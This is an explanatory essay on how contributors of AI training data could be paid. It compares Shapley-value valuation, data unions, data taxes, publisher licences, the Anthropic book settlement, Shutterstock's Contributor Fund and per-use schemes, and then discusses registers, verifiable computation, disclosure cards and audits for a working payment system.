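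Vincent and Hecht (2023), in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, repeated the exercise on artificial data in batches of 200 records, using a family of semivalues that includes Shapley and leave-one-out. The best record was worth 7.34 points of accuracy when most of the weight was on small coalitions, and 0.7 when most of it was on large ones. They suggest giving small coalitions more weight if a scheme must value individuals, because this could avoid very concentrated payments. But Diehl and Wilson showed that a valuer has the most freedom to change the results at small coalitions, so a more equal scheme may be easier to manipulate.

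In another simulation, American households received payments averaging $2,000. The choice of valuation method changed how much the payments varied and how much they favoured richer households.

### Necessary together, nearly worthless apart

A large model could not exist without people's data, but removing any one person's data makes no visible difference to it. Although the Shapley value still divides the whole gain among the contributors, how much each person receives depends heavily on whether people act separately or as a group.

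Suppose a developer earns $1 billion from a model trained on data from a million people. Data from any thousand of them would be enough for the best possible performance, and revenue rises in proportion to the number of contributors up to that point. If the developer and each contributor are separate players, the developer's Shapley value is 99.95% of the revenue, and the contributors share $500,000, or 50 cents each. If the contributors instead form a union that joins or refuses as a single player, the union and the developer each get half, or $500 per contributor, even though the data and model are the same.

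This makes collective bargaining more promising than measuring each person's contribution more accurately. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues for collective bargaining by information producers and against letting antitrust and data protection rules prevent it. It still calls for research on data valuation, so that both sides can better estimate what the data is worth.

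A union's power depends on its ability to withhold data. Companies have already copied much of the public web, so the people who wrote it can threaten only to withhold future work. A union of a million people would also struggle to stop a few thousand members from making a separate deal, and in this example the developer needs data from only a few thousand people.

### Taxes and public funds

A tax doesn't require contributors to organise or anyone to calculate the value of each person's data. In the Berggruen Institute's *A Data Dividend That Works*, a working group of scholars and practitioners treats data as a collective good. Vincent, one of its members, summarises its recommended first step as a tax on companies that depend on data, with the money going to public goods. The group suggested a company's number of users as a rough measure of that dependence.

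Vincent (2026) now proposes measuring dependence by how capable a company's AI is. The government would presume that part of the profit from a very capable system comes from data that belong to everyone, such as public posts and open-source code. If the system earns $10 billion in excess profit and the presumed share is 50%, the taxable amount is $5 billion. A company that can show that half of the data behind its system's capabilities came from licensed or similar sources would reduce this to $2.5 billion. This would give companies a reason to buy licences and record where their data came from.

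The scheme still requires some valuation. To earn the reduction, a company must run experiments that show which data sources produced which capabilities, and auditors must judge those experiments. This is easier than valuing the data of millions of people because the company compares only a few broad sources. The 50% figure is a placeholder. Vincent acknowledges that the plan fails if companies gain control of the auditors.

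Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, propose a one-time tax that AI companies pay in shares, so the public would benefit if the companies later became more valuable. Raghavan and Schneier (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data*, model their proposal on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays every Alaskan a yearly share of the state's oil revenue. The comparison is imperfect because Alaska's oil lies within its borders, while people all over the world wrote the text that trains American models. Vincent would prefer a global fund but thinks national or regional funds, which would pass some money on to shared projects, are more realistic.

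For general-purpose models, a tax that funds an equal dividend or public investment seems better than individual payments. It costs far less to administer, and nobody has to explain why one person's posts earned slightly more than another's. It also avoids a danger raised by the digital rights advocate Hayley Tsukayama. Vincent and Hecht report her warning that payments for data may push poor people to share more than is good for them.

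But a tax on profits would not help Ines and Maya, whose records would still sell for $44 and still expose each other. A dividend also gives C no reason to supply unusual data that costs $90,000 to share, and it pays an illustrator who has lost customers to AI the same as everyone else. The first problem calls for limits on data sales, the second for ordinary purchases, and the third for targeted support. Vincent acknowledges that economists also worry that badly designed taxes on AI would discourage investment.

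### Putting social effects into the utility function

A defender of the Shapley value can reply that the formula accepts any utility, including one that counts social effects. Bax already values data by the consequences of decisions. In one example, a correct decision is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth −500. A valuer could likewise add public benefits to the utility and subtract harms.

Suppose A's and B's records expose the same relatives, who lose the equivalent of 6 points in total whether the company uses one of the two data sets or both. The values of A, B and C change from 10, 10 and 16 to 7, 7 and 16. At $5,000 a point, A and B each receive $35,000 instead of $50,000, which leaves $30,000 of the $180,000 pool. The relatives are not players in the game, so they receive nothing under the formula, and someone has to decide separately to send them the money. If the company divides the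 full pool in proportion to the new values, C's payment rises from $80,000 to $96,000, so C profits from the harm to A's and B's relatives.

A model can have public benefits that earn the company nothing, such as saving hospitals money. If the value assigned to people's data includes those benefits, it can exceed what the company could pay, and the government would have to fund the difference.

The measurements would also be far harder to make than a test of accuracy. For every coalition, the valuer would have to:

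- identify everyone the coalition's model would affect, including people who appear in no record
- estimate what would happen to them, for instance how many customers an AI trained only on A's data would take from illustrators
- express privacy, income and health in one unit
- decide how much each person's gain or loss counts, a social choice like the make-up of the validation set

Market prices can't be used to measure privacy losses, because other people's sales push those prices down. Maya, for example, accepted $44 while losing $125. Asking people what they would pay to avoid a harm gives more weight to those with more money. The choice of how to weight different people's dollars matters just as much. In the stock-photo example, weighting every dollar equally favours paying for training data, while giving customers' dollars much more weight favours not paying.

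The additivity axiom helps a little, since the valuer can calculate the social effects separately and publish them next to the values for accuracy. Contributors could then dispute a doubtful estimate of harm without also disputing the accuracy values.

A separate account of social costs and benefits does not solve the problem in Luo and colleagues' model, where the harm to customers depends on whether and how the platform pays creators. The valuer would need to know the payments before computing the utility that determines them. In a model with two creators, an economist can solve for both at once. On a real platform, it would be more practical to track prices and creators' sales once payments begin, and to change the scheme if customers or creators are worse off.

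## How data contributors are paid now

Almost nobody today pays data contributors by measuring what their data did for a model, let alone for society. Companies pay for access to an archive, for a number of works, for hours of labour, or to end a lawsuit. The main arrangements differ in what triggers a payment, who sets the amount and how much reaches an individual:

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who sets the amount | How it is divided | What one person receives |
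|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated licence | Access to an archive or a platform's posts | The AI company and the owner of the archive | As the owner decides | Usually undisclosed, and nothing for Reddit's users |
| Anthropic book settlement | Past copying of a pirated book | The two sides, with a judge's approval | Equally per claimed book, then among its owners | About $3,127 per book, often halved |
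| Shutterstock's Contributor Fund | Sale of a data set that includes the work | Shutterstock and its customers | By volume of works | Under one cent per image per half-year in 2023 |
| Payment per use | An AI system fetches, displays or cites a work | The publisher, or a collective acting for it | By counting uses, sometimes with weights | Mostly undisclosed |
| Work to order | Hours worked or items completed | The company that orders the data | Each person earns their own pay | A wage or a rate per item |
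| Statutory licence (proposed) | Use of any protected work | A regulator | Probably through collecting societies | Nothing yet |

### Licences with publishers and platforms

The largest licence fees go to organisations that own an archive or control a platform. Quartz reports that OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, publisher of the Wall Street Journal, more than $250 million over five years. Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, and the academic publisher Wiley made two deals worth $23 million and $21 million. Most of the early deals set a flat annual fee, so the two sides did not have to value individual articles.

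It is harder to find out how much of this money reaches the people who wrote the articles. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) collects 73 publicly known deals. Only six mention sharing revenue with the people who produced the data, and only one of those six has a published amount, $2,500. Another 15 deals, worth $677.3 million in total, have a published price but no revenue sharing.

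Jia, Oala and colleagues conclude that creators' royalties round to zero. This is true of the deals with public terms, but 57 of the 73 deals have no published price, and some publishers may pass money on to creators without announcing it. Reddit's data licences had a total contract value of $203 million over two to three years, and the volunteers who wrote the posts received nothing.

Once a company has paid authors a flat fee, they also gain nothing from keeping the data accurate or the consent records up to date. Reddit wants to move away from flat fees. According to Quartz, it has discussed a new deal with Google and OpenAI under which it would earn more as its posts become more valuable to AI answers. That would tie Reddit's income to a measure of contribution, but not the income of the people who write the posts.

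### One price for every book

The lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic* produced the largest known payment to individual authors. Three writers sued the AI company Anthropic for downloading books from two pirate libraries. As the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports, a federal judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Each claimed book receives an equal share, which Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates as follows:

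| | |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three writers who sued | −$45,000 |
| Left for owners of the books | $1,377,538,692 |
| Books claimed | 440,490 |
| **Per book** | **$3,127** |

Owners claimed 91% of the 482,460 eligible books. Money for unclaimed books goes to the other claimants. If every owner had filed, the payment would have been about $2,855 per book.

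If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default, receiving about $1,564 each. An author whose rights have reverted keeps the whole amount. Many authors resent the equal split because they see themselves as the injured party. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and expects to receive half of the payment for each, a total that Writer Beware estimates at about $21 million.

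According to the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement site, about 70% of each award was due to be sent in the week of 23 November 2026, and the rest after Anthropic's final deposit. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) puts the first instalment at $2,203.56 per book. If a book's owners disagree about the split, payment is delayed, and a court-appointed special master settles any dispute they can't resolve themselves.

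The Anthropic settlement pays the same $3,127 for a bestseller as for an obscure monograph, regardless of whether the book improved a model. Anthropic has told the court that no part of either pirate collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially, although the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the money as payment for pirated copies used to train the chatbot Claude. If Anthropic is right, the pirated copies are null players for those models, so their owners are paid for copies with a Shapley value of zero.

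The settlement amount makes sense as the price of a legal risk. American law allows courts to award between $750 and $150,000 per book for wilful infringement, and the judge noted that the settlement pays about four times the minimum. Some authors objected that this was too far below the maximum. The judge answered that they might have won nothing at trial, and that a very large verdict might not have survived an appeal.

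Eligibility depended more on copyright paperwork than on a book's content. To qualify, a book needed a timely registration with the US Copyright Office, which also makes its owner eligible for those damages. Anthropic allegedly downloaded more than seven million books, though many may have been duplicates, and fewer than half a million are on the list. Owners of books left off it receive nothing from the fund but keep the right to sue. Owners who were paid gave up only claims about Anthropic's past copying, so they can still sue over what its models write.

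### Shutterstock: paying by the number of works

Shutterstock, a stock-image company, has sold data sets to AI developers since 2021, and it publishes its rule for sharing the proceeds. Shutterstock (2024) describes the steps:

1. A customer pays for a data set that Shutterstock has put together for its needs, such as pictures of food or traffic.
2. Contributors receive 20% of that revenue on average.
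3. Each contributor's share is proportional to the volume of their content and metadata in the data sets sold.
4. The money collects in a Contributor Fund, together with earnings from AI-generated pictures that customers download, and Shutterstock pays it out periodically.

These steps divide payment into base, percentage and shares, as Farchy and Blain recommend, and use a count of works where they might have used a Shapley value. The company last updated the page in October 2024, but Luo and colleagues still based the payments in their November 2026 model on the fund.

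The best evidence about individual payments is a small 2023 survey by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports that he asked 58 others what they had received. For half a year, the average was $0.0078 per image, the figure Farchy and Blain cite, and the median was $0.0069. The average per portfolio was $46, but most people received less because a few very large portfolios raised the average. The median portfolio had 2,112 images, which would earn about $15 at the median rate.

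Kneschke estimated that Shutterstock's whole payout in May 2023 was $4.24 million. This figure is rough because the photographers who answered may not have been typical. It also looks low compared with the company's income. Quartz reports that Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023 and expected $138 million in 2024. Two payouts like the one in May would total $8.5 million a year, but contributors' 20% share would be $20.8 million for 2023 and $27.6 million for 2024.

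The gap could have innocent explanations. The May payment probably reflected earlier, smaller sales, and the fund pays out only after it has built up. But contributors can't check, because their accounts don't show which of their pictures went into which data set. Shutterstock keeps that record in an internal database.

Paying out a larger share of the revenue would not make the payments large. Kneschke's total implies a library of about 615 million images, so 20% of the 2024 revenue comes to 4.5 cents per image for the year, and all of it would come to 22 cents. No rule for dividing the money could give the typical contributor a significant income, though a rule based on contribution could give a few people much more.

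Paying by volume would treat A, B and C very differently from the Shapley value. If A and B each hold 40,000 records and C holds 20,000, the $180,000 pool gives A and B $72,000 each and C only $36,000, although C's data are scarce and cost $90,000 to share. If B registers a second copy of everything and nobody notices, B's payment rises to about $103,000 and C's falls to about $26,000. B gains twice as much from copying as it did under the Shapley value. A company that selects data carefully can prevent some of this by leaving out duplicates and useless pictures. Selection is then a rough form of valuation, which can only include or exclude each work.

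Contributors have little say in the terms. Shutterstock relies on its general terms of service for the right to include their work in its data sets. It added an opt-out in January 2023, eighteen months after launching them, and the opt-out applies only to future data sets. Shutterstock reports that only about 1% of contributors have opted out, which could mean that most are content, or that few people change a default setting when $15 is at stake.

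One contributor told the inquiry into Shutterstock's merger with its rival Getty Images that the platforms can dictate prices and contracts because they dominate the market for creative work (UK government, *Contributor responses to the interim report*, 2026). Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues made the same monopsony complaint about data in general. Contributors' threat to withhold pictures is also weaker than it was, because Shutterstock increasingly depends on customers who buy in bulk. The company reports that in 2025 the division that sells data grew by more than 10% while its business selling individual pictures struggled.

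### Charging for each use

Training happens rarely, but an AI search service consults publishers' pages every time someone asks a question. Quartz describes a shift towards paying publishers whenever a system fetches their pages or uses them for *grounding*, which means checking an answer against a source. In the simplest version, an AI company pays a fee per *crawl*, each time its software downloads a page. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* describes one way to organise such payments, a standard for websites called Really Simple Licensing. Publishers state their terms in a form that software can read, and a collective negotiates and collects royalties for them.

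A server can easily count downloads, but the count is a poor measure of value because a company may fetch a page once and use it in one answer or in a million. Charging for display is more closely tied to the use that customers see. Getty Images signed a display agreement with OpenAI in June 2026, having earlier sued another AI developer, Stability AI, over training on its pictures. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, asks whether the agreement will treat the artists fairly.

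The closest thing to payment by contribution is a collective licence that Yahoo joined in November 2026 as its first customer. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) reports that publishers' allocations depend on how much of their content an AI product uses, how it uses it, and whether it credits them. Using an article only to check a fact might earn the publisher less than other uses. Quartz reports that ProRata, an AI search company, pays publishers half of all revenue from its Gist.AI product.

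There is no public evidence that either scheme uses Shapley values, and neither has a published total of payments to date. Weights based on counting uses don't account for duplication. If two newspapers carry the same agency report and an answer draws on both, each gets full credit. Shapley values would split the credit between them, as they do for A and B.

### The streaming dispute

People have long argued over how services like Spotify should divide subscription fees. Music services mostly use a *pro-rata* rule, which Luo and colleagues liken to Shutterstock's fund. They pool all subscriptions and pay artists in proportion to their plays. Under the rival *user-centric* rule, the service divides each subscriber's fee among only the artists that subscriber played.

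Suppose two people each pay $10 to a streaming service that takes no cut. One plays 900 songs, all by artist X, and the other plays 100 songs, all by artist Y. The pro-rata rule gives X $18 and Y $2, so $8 of the second subscriber's fee goes to X, whom that subscriber never played. The user-centric rule gives each artist $10.

If each subscriber would cancel without their favourite artist, then each artist brings in $10, and the user-centric payments equal the Shapley values. Defenders of the pro-rata rule can answer that every play should count equally, and that X shouldn't earn a ninth as much per play as Y just because X's fan listens more. The two sides disagree about whether the utility should measure subscriptions or listening, and the Shapley axioms don't settle that question.

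The rules also differ in how easily someone can cheat. Suppose Y opens another account for $10 and uses it to play Y's songs 9,000 times. Under the pro-rata rule, Y has 91% of all plays and collects $27.30 of the $30 pool. After paying for the account, Y is left with $17.30 instead of $2. Under the user-centric rule, Y only gets back the $10 spent on the account and gains nothing.

An AI search service with subscribers faces the same choice. If it pools their fees, a few people who ask hundreds of questions a day could determine where most of the money goes, and a publisher could profit by paying for accounts that ask questions its own pages answer best. Dividing each subscriber's fee separately would remove most of that profit, but the service would have to record which sources each person's answers drew on, which would reduce their privacy.

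### Wages and small change

People who write or label training examples to order receive an hourly wage or a fixed rate per item. The company agrees the price before anyone knows how much the data will improve the model, so the worker's pay doesn't depend on whether the examples turn out to be useless or very valuable. This is the fixed offer from the discussion of truthful payments. It meets the participation condition for everyone who accepts, provided they judge their own costs correctly, and nobody has to calculate a value or report a cost. It comes closer than any other current arrangement to treating data as labour, but it can't compensate people for data that already exists, such as a photograph taken ten years ago.

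People are paid very little for personal data that already exist. Vana, a company that started at MIT, has more than a million people contributing data to shared pools, and it told reporters that a typical payout is a few dollars. Its chief executive, Anna Kazlauskas, says that one person's data are worth little but pooled data from thousands or millions of people are "really valuable". Pooling improves the contributors' bargaining position, as in the example of the union and the developer, but the money still has to be split among a million people.

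### Licences set by a collective or by law

Most authors and artists have no contract with any AI company, and there are too many of them to negotiate individually. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, accepts that licensing each work separately would be unwieldy, but it also sees significant hurdles for collective licences. Gervais and Finlay (2026) are more confident, arguing in *Collective Management* that collecting societies, which already license music and books in bulk, are uniquely equipped for the task. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells such licences, published their paper.

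Farchy and Blain report that direct negotiations are still rare in France and many other countries. They propose a voluntary marketplace where AI developers could get access, permission and a price for defined catalogues in one place. Existing societies and publishers would help run it, and it would need no new law. They are wary of compulsory payments, partly because public authorities are slow to adjust rates to the market.

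A study for the European Parliament (2025) favours *statutory licensing*, in which the law lets any developer use protected works and a regulator sets the royalty. In the study's economic model, this does better than voluntary licensing under most assumptions, because negotiation is expensive and too many owners would opt out. The royalty also provides some money for new work, unlike an exception that lets developers train for free.

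A statutory licence takes away contributors' right to refuse. If C forbids commercial use of its data, the licence allows that use anyway, and C is paid for it. Contributors also lose the threat to withhold data, which gave the union its share in the earlier example, and a regulator decides the payment instead of the parties bargaining over it. That may be a good exchange for an illustrator whose refusal no company would notice, but it is a poor one for News Corp.

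The European Parliament has leaned towards voluntary agreements. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) summarises a resolution of 10 March 2026 that urges the European Commission to make collective licences easier and to require full transparency from AI providers. If a provider failed to comply, the law would presume that it had infringed copyright unless it proved otherwise. Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026) argues that the text should be more decisive. The presumption could still matter more than any royalty formula if it became law, because a rightholder who suspects that a company used a work now has to prove it from outside the company, which few can do.

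### Why simple rules win

Individuals rarely take part in the negotiation. In the collection by Jia, Oala and colleagues, OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals, and more than 40% of the deals went to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Perplexity. The sellers include platforms whose terms of service already give them the rights they need. Luo and colleagues treat this as the normal arrangement when there is no compensation, citing Reddit and Meta, where users must accept that their posts may be used for training. Two large companies that agree on a lump sum have no reason to pay for a calculation of what each person contributed.

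When individuals receive substantial payments for their data, the reason is usually legal. At Kneschke's average rate, an image would take about 200,000 years to earn what a book earned in the Anthropic settlement. The two aren't strictly comparable, because a book contains far more than a picture and the settlement is a single payment for a wrong. But no plausible difference in how much a book and a picture improve a model would explain so large a gap. The books' copyright owners could threaten to sue for damages, while the photographers had agreed to the terms.

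Simple rules also cost less to run. The settlement reserves about $41 per claimed book for administration, which covers finding owners, checking claims and sending money, but no valuation. The administrators wrote to nearly 595,000 potential claimants using contact details from more than 170 publishers, among other sources. Shutterstock can afford to pay out fractions of a cent only because it already has an account for every contributor. Computing Shapley values would add to these costs.

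Much of the data already in use lacks the provenance records that more refined payment schemes need. Jia, Oala and colleagues cite a review of over 1,800 data sets in which more than 70% omitted licence information, and where a licence was given it was wrong more than half the time. They argue that without records, contributors can't show what they supplied, so they bargain badly and accept a lump sum, which leaves nobody with a reason to keep records. Equal pay per book needs only a list of books and their owners, and even that list led to disputes.

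In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, Weyl and Castro Fernandez think there is an easy middle course between counting works and measuring each contribution. They consider current valuation methods impractical, but note that developers already produce two useful sets of numbers whenever they train a model. One is the *data mixture*, the proportions in which a developer blends journalism, code, social media and other sources. If a developer gives journalism more weight than its volume would suggest, that shows what it thinks journalism is worth relative to the rest. The other is *scaling laws*, which describe how measured performance changes with the amounts of data and computing power. Weyl and Castro Fernandez use these to estimate how much of a model's total value comes from its data.

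Pricing data by its weight in the training mixture would rely on decisions that developers make for their own benefit and would need no extra training runs. But as with every value that the payer computes, the payer would have a reason to lower it. A developer could give expensive sources less weight, or claim that it had, and because developers keep their mixtures secret, a false claim would be hard to detect. The method also prices whole categories, so a newspaper would learn only what journalism as a whole had earned, and newspapers would still have to agree on how to split it.

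## What a working payment system needs beyond the algorithm

Paying people by measured contribution takes more work than paying a flat fee. Before the company can pay A, B and C, it has to establish whose data it holds, agree with them on what to measure, and give them a way to check the result. Researchers have built tools, mostly prototypes, for parts of this work. The rest depends on contracts, records and institutions.

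### Ownership and consent

The company should start with a register that records who supplied each file, when and how they collected it, who else has rights in it, and which models the company has trained on it. These entries can change payments substantially. For example, A's payment can be $50,000 if B collected its data independently and $105,000 if B copied A's. The company should also check each supplier's identity, since someone who registers the same data under two names can earn more.

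To test the register, an auditor can pick 100 files at random and try to trace each one back to a person with the right to license it and forward to the models that used it. If all 100 can be traced both ways, the true failure rate is probably below 3%, so at most about $5,400 of a $180,000 pool would be at risk of going to the wrong person.

Jia, Oala and colleagues argue that the records must also cover what developers did with the data, because filters, training settings and random variation all affect how much a file contributes. With existing tools, people enter this information by hand. Common machine-learning software such as PyTorch could log it automatically, but the group has not built or piloted such a system. The log would have to represent combinations of sources from potentially millions of people without becoming too large to manage, and developers may not want to reveal how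 they process data.

Owning data is separate from agreeing to a particular use of it. Jia, Oala and colleagues report that in 2017 the UK Information Commissioner criticised a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, for not adequately informing patients that it would use their records in its work with the AI company DeepMind. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned companies that quietly changing their terms of service to allow new uses of data may be deceptive. A signature on a general contract is therefore weak evidence that someone agreed to let their data be used for commercial AI training.

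Withdrawal is harder. A company can delete a file in minutes, but a model that it has already trained still reflects the file. A workable contract can promise to leave the data out of the next version, and to keep paying the contributor until the company retires the old one. Suppose B withdraws at the end of June, the company replaces the model at once, and revenue arrives evenly over the year:

| | A | B | C |
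|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | $25,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| July to December | $52,500 | $0 | $37,500 |
| Whole year | $77,500 | $25,000 | $77,500 |

The model retrained without B's data is as accurate as the old one because A's data repeat B's. A now earns $27,500 more than if B had stayed, which gives A a reason to encourage B to leave, so the contract should forbid contributors from paying each other to leave. Before launch, the company can rehearse a withdrawal by removing a dummy contributor and counting the days until a model without the dummy's data goes into service.

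### Fixing the utility function early

Contributors can agree on a utility more easily before they know which one favours them, so the company should write down in advance everything that could change the values: the learning algorithm and its settings, the score, the validation set, the smallest coalition that counts as trained, the treatment of missing entries, and the number of repeated runs.

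The company can then publish a cryptographic hash of the specification, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the payments arrive, contributors can compute the hash again to confirm that the text has not changed. To check whether the specification is complete, the company can give it to an outside engineer with some stand-in data and ask for the seven trained models. Each question the engineer has to ask points to a choice the company has not written down.

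A hash proves that the file existed on a certain date, but the company could already have tried several versions on data it held from an earlier project. Diehl and Wilson doubt that transparency is enough if the valuer remains free to choose any utility. They suggest that the people concerned could agree on a specification together, or regulators could set standards for a particular field. They also see an honest use for a dishonest valuer's search methods, which is finding out whose pay is most sensitive to the specification.

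### Who runs the calculation

The valuer should have nothing to gain from any particular split. An accounting firm or a university department could do the work for a fixed fee, and could receive the data sets under code names so that it doesn't know whose they are. This only works if contributors are allowed to show the valuer their data, and hospitals, for example, often aren't.

*ZK-VALUE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong when whoever calculates the payments has an interest in the result. In its example, a marketplace operator divides $1 million among hospitals that sell patient data to a drug company. The operator quietly moves 5% of the money from a small rural hospital to a large one that is an important client. The rural hospital sees only its own payment, and privacy rules stop the regulator from seeing the records it would need to repeat the calculation.

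One solution is to do without a valuer. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. Each seller gives the buyer a small sample of data. The buyer trains many models on subsets of the samples, then uses the results to train a predictor that estimates how useful any data set would be.
2. The buyer and the sellers run this predictor together under encryption, so that nobody sees anyone else's data.
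3. The same computation gives the buyer the Shapley values, an encrypted copy of each seller's data, and a hash of each key that unlocks a copy.
4. The buyer locks a payment for each seller on a blockchain. A seller can collect the money only by publishing the key.
5. The buyer uses the key to decrypt the data.

Because one computation both values and encrypts the data, a seller can't get a high valuation with good data and then deliver bad data. The buyer also can't take the data without paying. In simulations, processing 2,000 images took up to five hours with buyer and seller in the same country, and up to 16 hours with them on different continents. Tian and colleagues also tested whether sellers with noisier data received lower values. The correlation was above 0.5 in every setting, which makes the values useful for choosing sellers but only a rough basis for setting their pay.

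The buyer still has a lot of control because it supplies the validation set, trains the predictor, and sees the values before it locks any money. At $5,000 a point, it could buy only A's and C's data for $130,000, get the full 36 points of accuracy, and leave B with nothing. To prevent this, the contract would have to require the buyer to buy the whole group's data or none of it. Security also depends on either the buyer or all the sellers being honest. Once a seller has published a key, the buyer has a readable copy, so the seller has no technical way to withdraw the data.

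ZK-Value, built by Wang, Ma and colleagues, still relies on an operator with a stake in the result, but requires it to prove its work. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Each seller first publishes a commitment to their data, which reveals nothing about the data but would expose any later substitution. The buyer does the same for the validation set. The operator then calculates the values and issues a proof that they follow from the committed data and the agreed rule. Each seller receives only their own values, and anyone can check the proof.

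Proving that the operator trained a model on every coalition would take far too much computation, so ZK-Value uses a simpler utility. The operator draws random planes through the space of records and puts records that fall on the same side of every plane in the same bucket. Records in the same bucket are usually similar. For each validation example, the utility of a coalition is the fraction of its records in the example's bucket that carry the right label. If the bucket holds *M* records, of which *M*⁺ have the right label, and *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*, the Shapley values for two or more records are

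$$s_{\text{right}} = \frac{H}{M} - \frac{(M^+ - 1)(H - 1)}{M(M-1)}, \qquad s_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{M^+(H-1)}{M(M-1)}$$

If two of the three records in a bucket have the right label, those two are worth 0.47 each and the third is worth −0.28. The values add up to 0.67, the fraction of right labels in the bucket. The operator repeats this for every validation example and several sets of planes, and averages the results. The proof has to cover only counts of records, which take much less computation to verify than distances between every pair.

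Producing a proof on a server with 64 processor cores took between 6 and 135 seconds for ten data sets of up to 10,000 records, 24 minutes for a collection of 60,000 images and 38 minutes for one of 50,000. Checking a proof took less than five seconds, but the proofs are large, from about 356 megabytes to 1.2 gigabytes. Wang and colleagues report that their values find corrupted records almost as well as exact nearest-neighbour Shapley values, differing by at most 0.033 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their results support this for mislabelled records, but for records with noisy features their method was up to 0.076 worse on one data set and up to 0.156 better on another.

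In the hospital example, ZK-Value would expose the 5% transfer. It would not stop a seller from submitting invented or stolen records, and the operator would still see all the raw data. The method covers only classification, so it can't value text for a chatbot. It proves the result of a bucket count, which is only a proxy for the accuracy of the buyer's model. Most importantly, a proof that the operator followed the agreed rule doesn't show that the rule was good, since all three scoring rules in the example could have valid proofs. The contributors should fix the random planes in advance, or the operator could try many draws and keep the one that favours its client.

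### Disclosure and explanations

A contributor needs a document that explains how the company reached the values. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* proposes a standard form, the DValCard, with six sections:

- an introduction with dates and versions
- a flowchart showing when in development the valuation took place
- the data, including how developers prepared them
- the method, including the algorithm, the score and the validation set
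- the resulting values and what the developers did with them
- ethical issues and recommendations

The example card covers 1,600 records of handwritten digits. It lists the lowest and highest values, −0.016 and 0.018, and records that the digits 3 to 6 were overrepresented among the fifth of records that the researchers discarded for their low values. Discarding them made the model less accurate, so the card includes a warning against using the values to choose which records to discard. Calculating the values took about 24 hours on a laptop.

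The argument for such cards is that a routine choice in preparing data can substantially change the data's calculated value. The researchers removed 1%, 10% or 30% of the entries from nine data sets, dealt with the gaps in 12 common ways, and recalculated the values with four methods, including Shapley and Banzhaf. On a survey about contraception, the ranking after deleting incomplete columns had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking after estimating the missing entries. Even records with no missing entries changed value. The researchers call the ranking changes statistically significant, but their test shows only that the rankings are related, so the size of the correlation is better evidence of how much they changed.

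They conclude that naive use of these values is unsuitable for setting pay. They also object that people must hand over their data before learning the price, and suggest that a price set in advance, without any algorithm, would often be fairer and more consistent. A guaranteed minimum would answer the timing objection. If the company promised C at least $90,000, C could decide whether to take part before anyone trained a model.

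For payments, a card would also need to list the revenue base, the percentage that goes to contributors, the price per point, the treatment of negative values, and the payments under other defensible utilities. A company with three contributors can print the utility of every coalition, but one with 22 hospitals would have to publish the joining orders it sampled. The card records the valuer's choices without justifying them, and a dishonest valuer can enter false information. The researchers admit that persuading companies to adopt the cards and enforcing the standard may both be hard.

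Contributors will often ask why someone else earned more. For a small group, the breakdown into sub-games that Nizri and colleagues tested explains the difference by how contributions overlap and combine. Si and Pei (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, explain why one owner has a higher value than another by finding the smallest set of the first owner's records that would reverse the order if it moved to the second owner.

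One experiment tested this on hotel bookings, treating each month's bookings as belonging to a different owner and valuing them for predicting cancellations. The March and April bookings each had a Shapley value about 1.0 higher than January's. On average, reversing the order took moving 19% of March's records to January, compared with 54% of April's, so March's lead depended on fewer records. Owners could use this information to decide which records to check for errors, and companies could use it to decide what to collect next.

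The explanations are not always reliable enough to settle a dispute. Finding the smallest set of records is computationally intractable in general, so Si and Pei move one record at a time, choosing the one that seems to close the gap fastest. When they compared May with January, repeated runs gave the same 18 records. For April, the set's size ranged from 13 to 40 of the month's 45 records. On data small enough to find the true smallest set, the method usually picked too many records, and its sets only partly overlapped with the correct ones. It also has to train new models for every sample, which limits it to small data sets and simple models.

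Explanations can also compromise privacy. The records that explain C's lead over A belong to C, and showing them to A would give away part of what C is selling. The company could give C the full list and tell A only how many records it contains. Even a perfect explanation accounts for the gap only under the chosen utility, and another utility could change or reverse it.

The company should test whether people can use the explanation, whatever form it takes. It could send volunteers statements with a deliberate error of a few thousand dollars and count how many find the error.

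### Audits and appeals

An auditor who repeats the calculation and compares the payments needs to know how much difference to expect from chance. Suppose each model's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point between training runs. The formula combines seven of these measurements, and their errors partly cancel, which leaves a standard error of a third of a point for each contributor, or about $1,700 at $5,000 a point. Two honest valuers' payments to the same contributor would then differ by more than about $4,700 only one time in twenty. A 5% transfer like the one in the hospital example would move $9,000 of this pool, so the audit would probably catch it. Training each model four times and averaging the results would halve the difference expected from chance.

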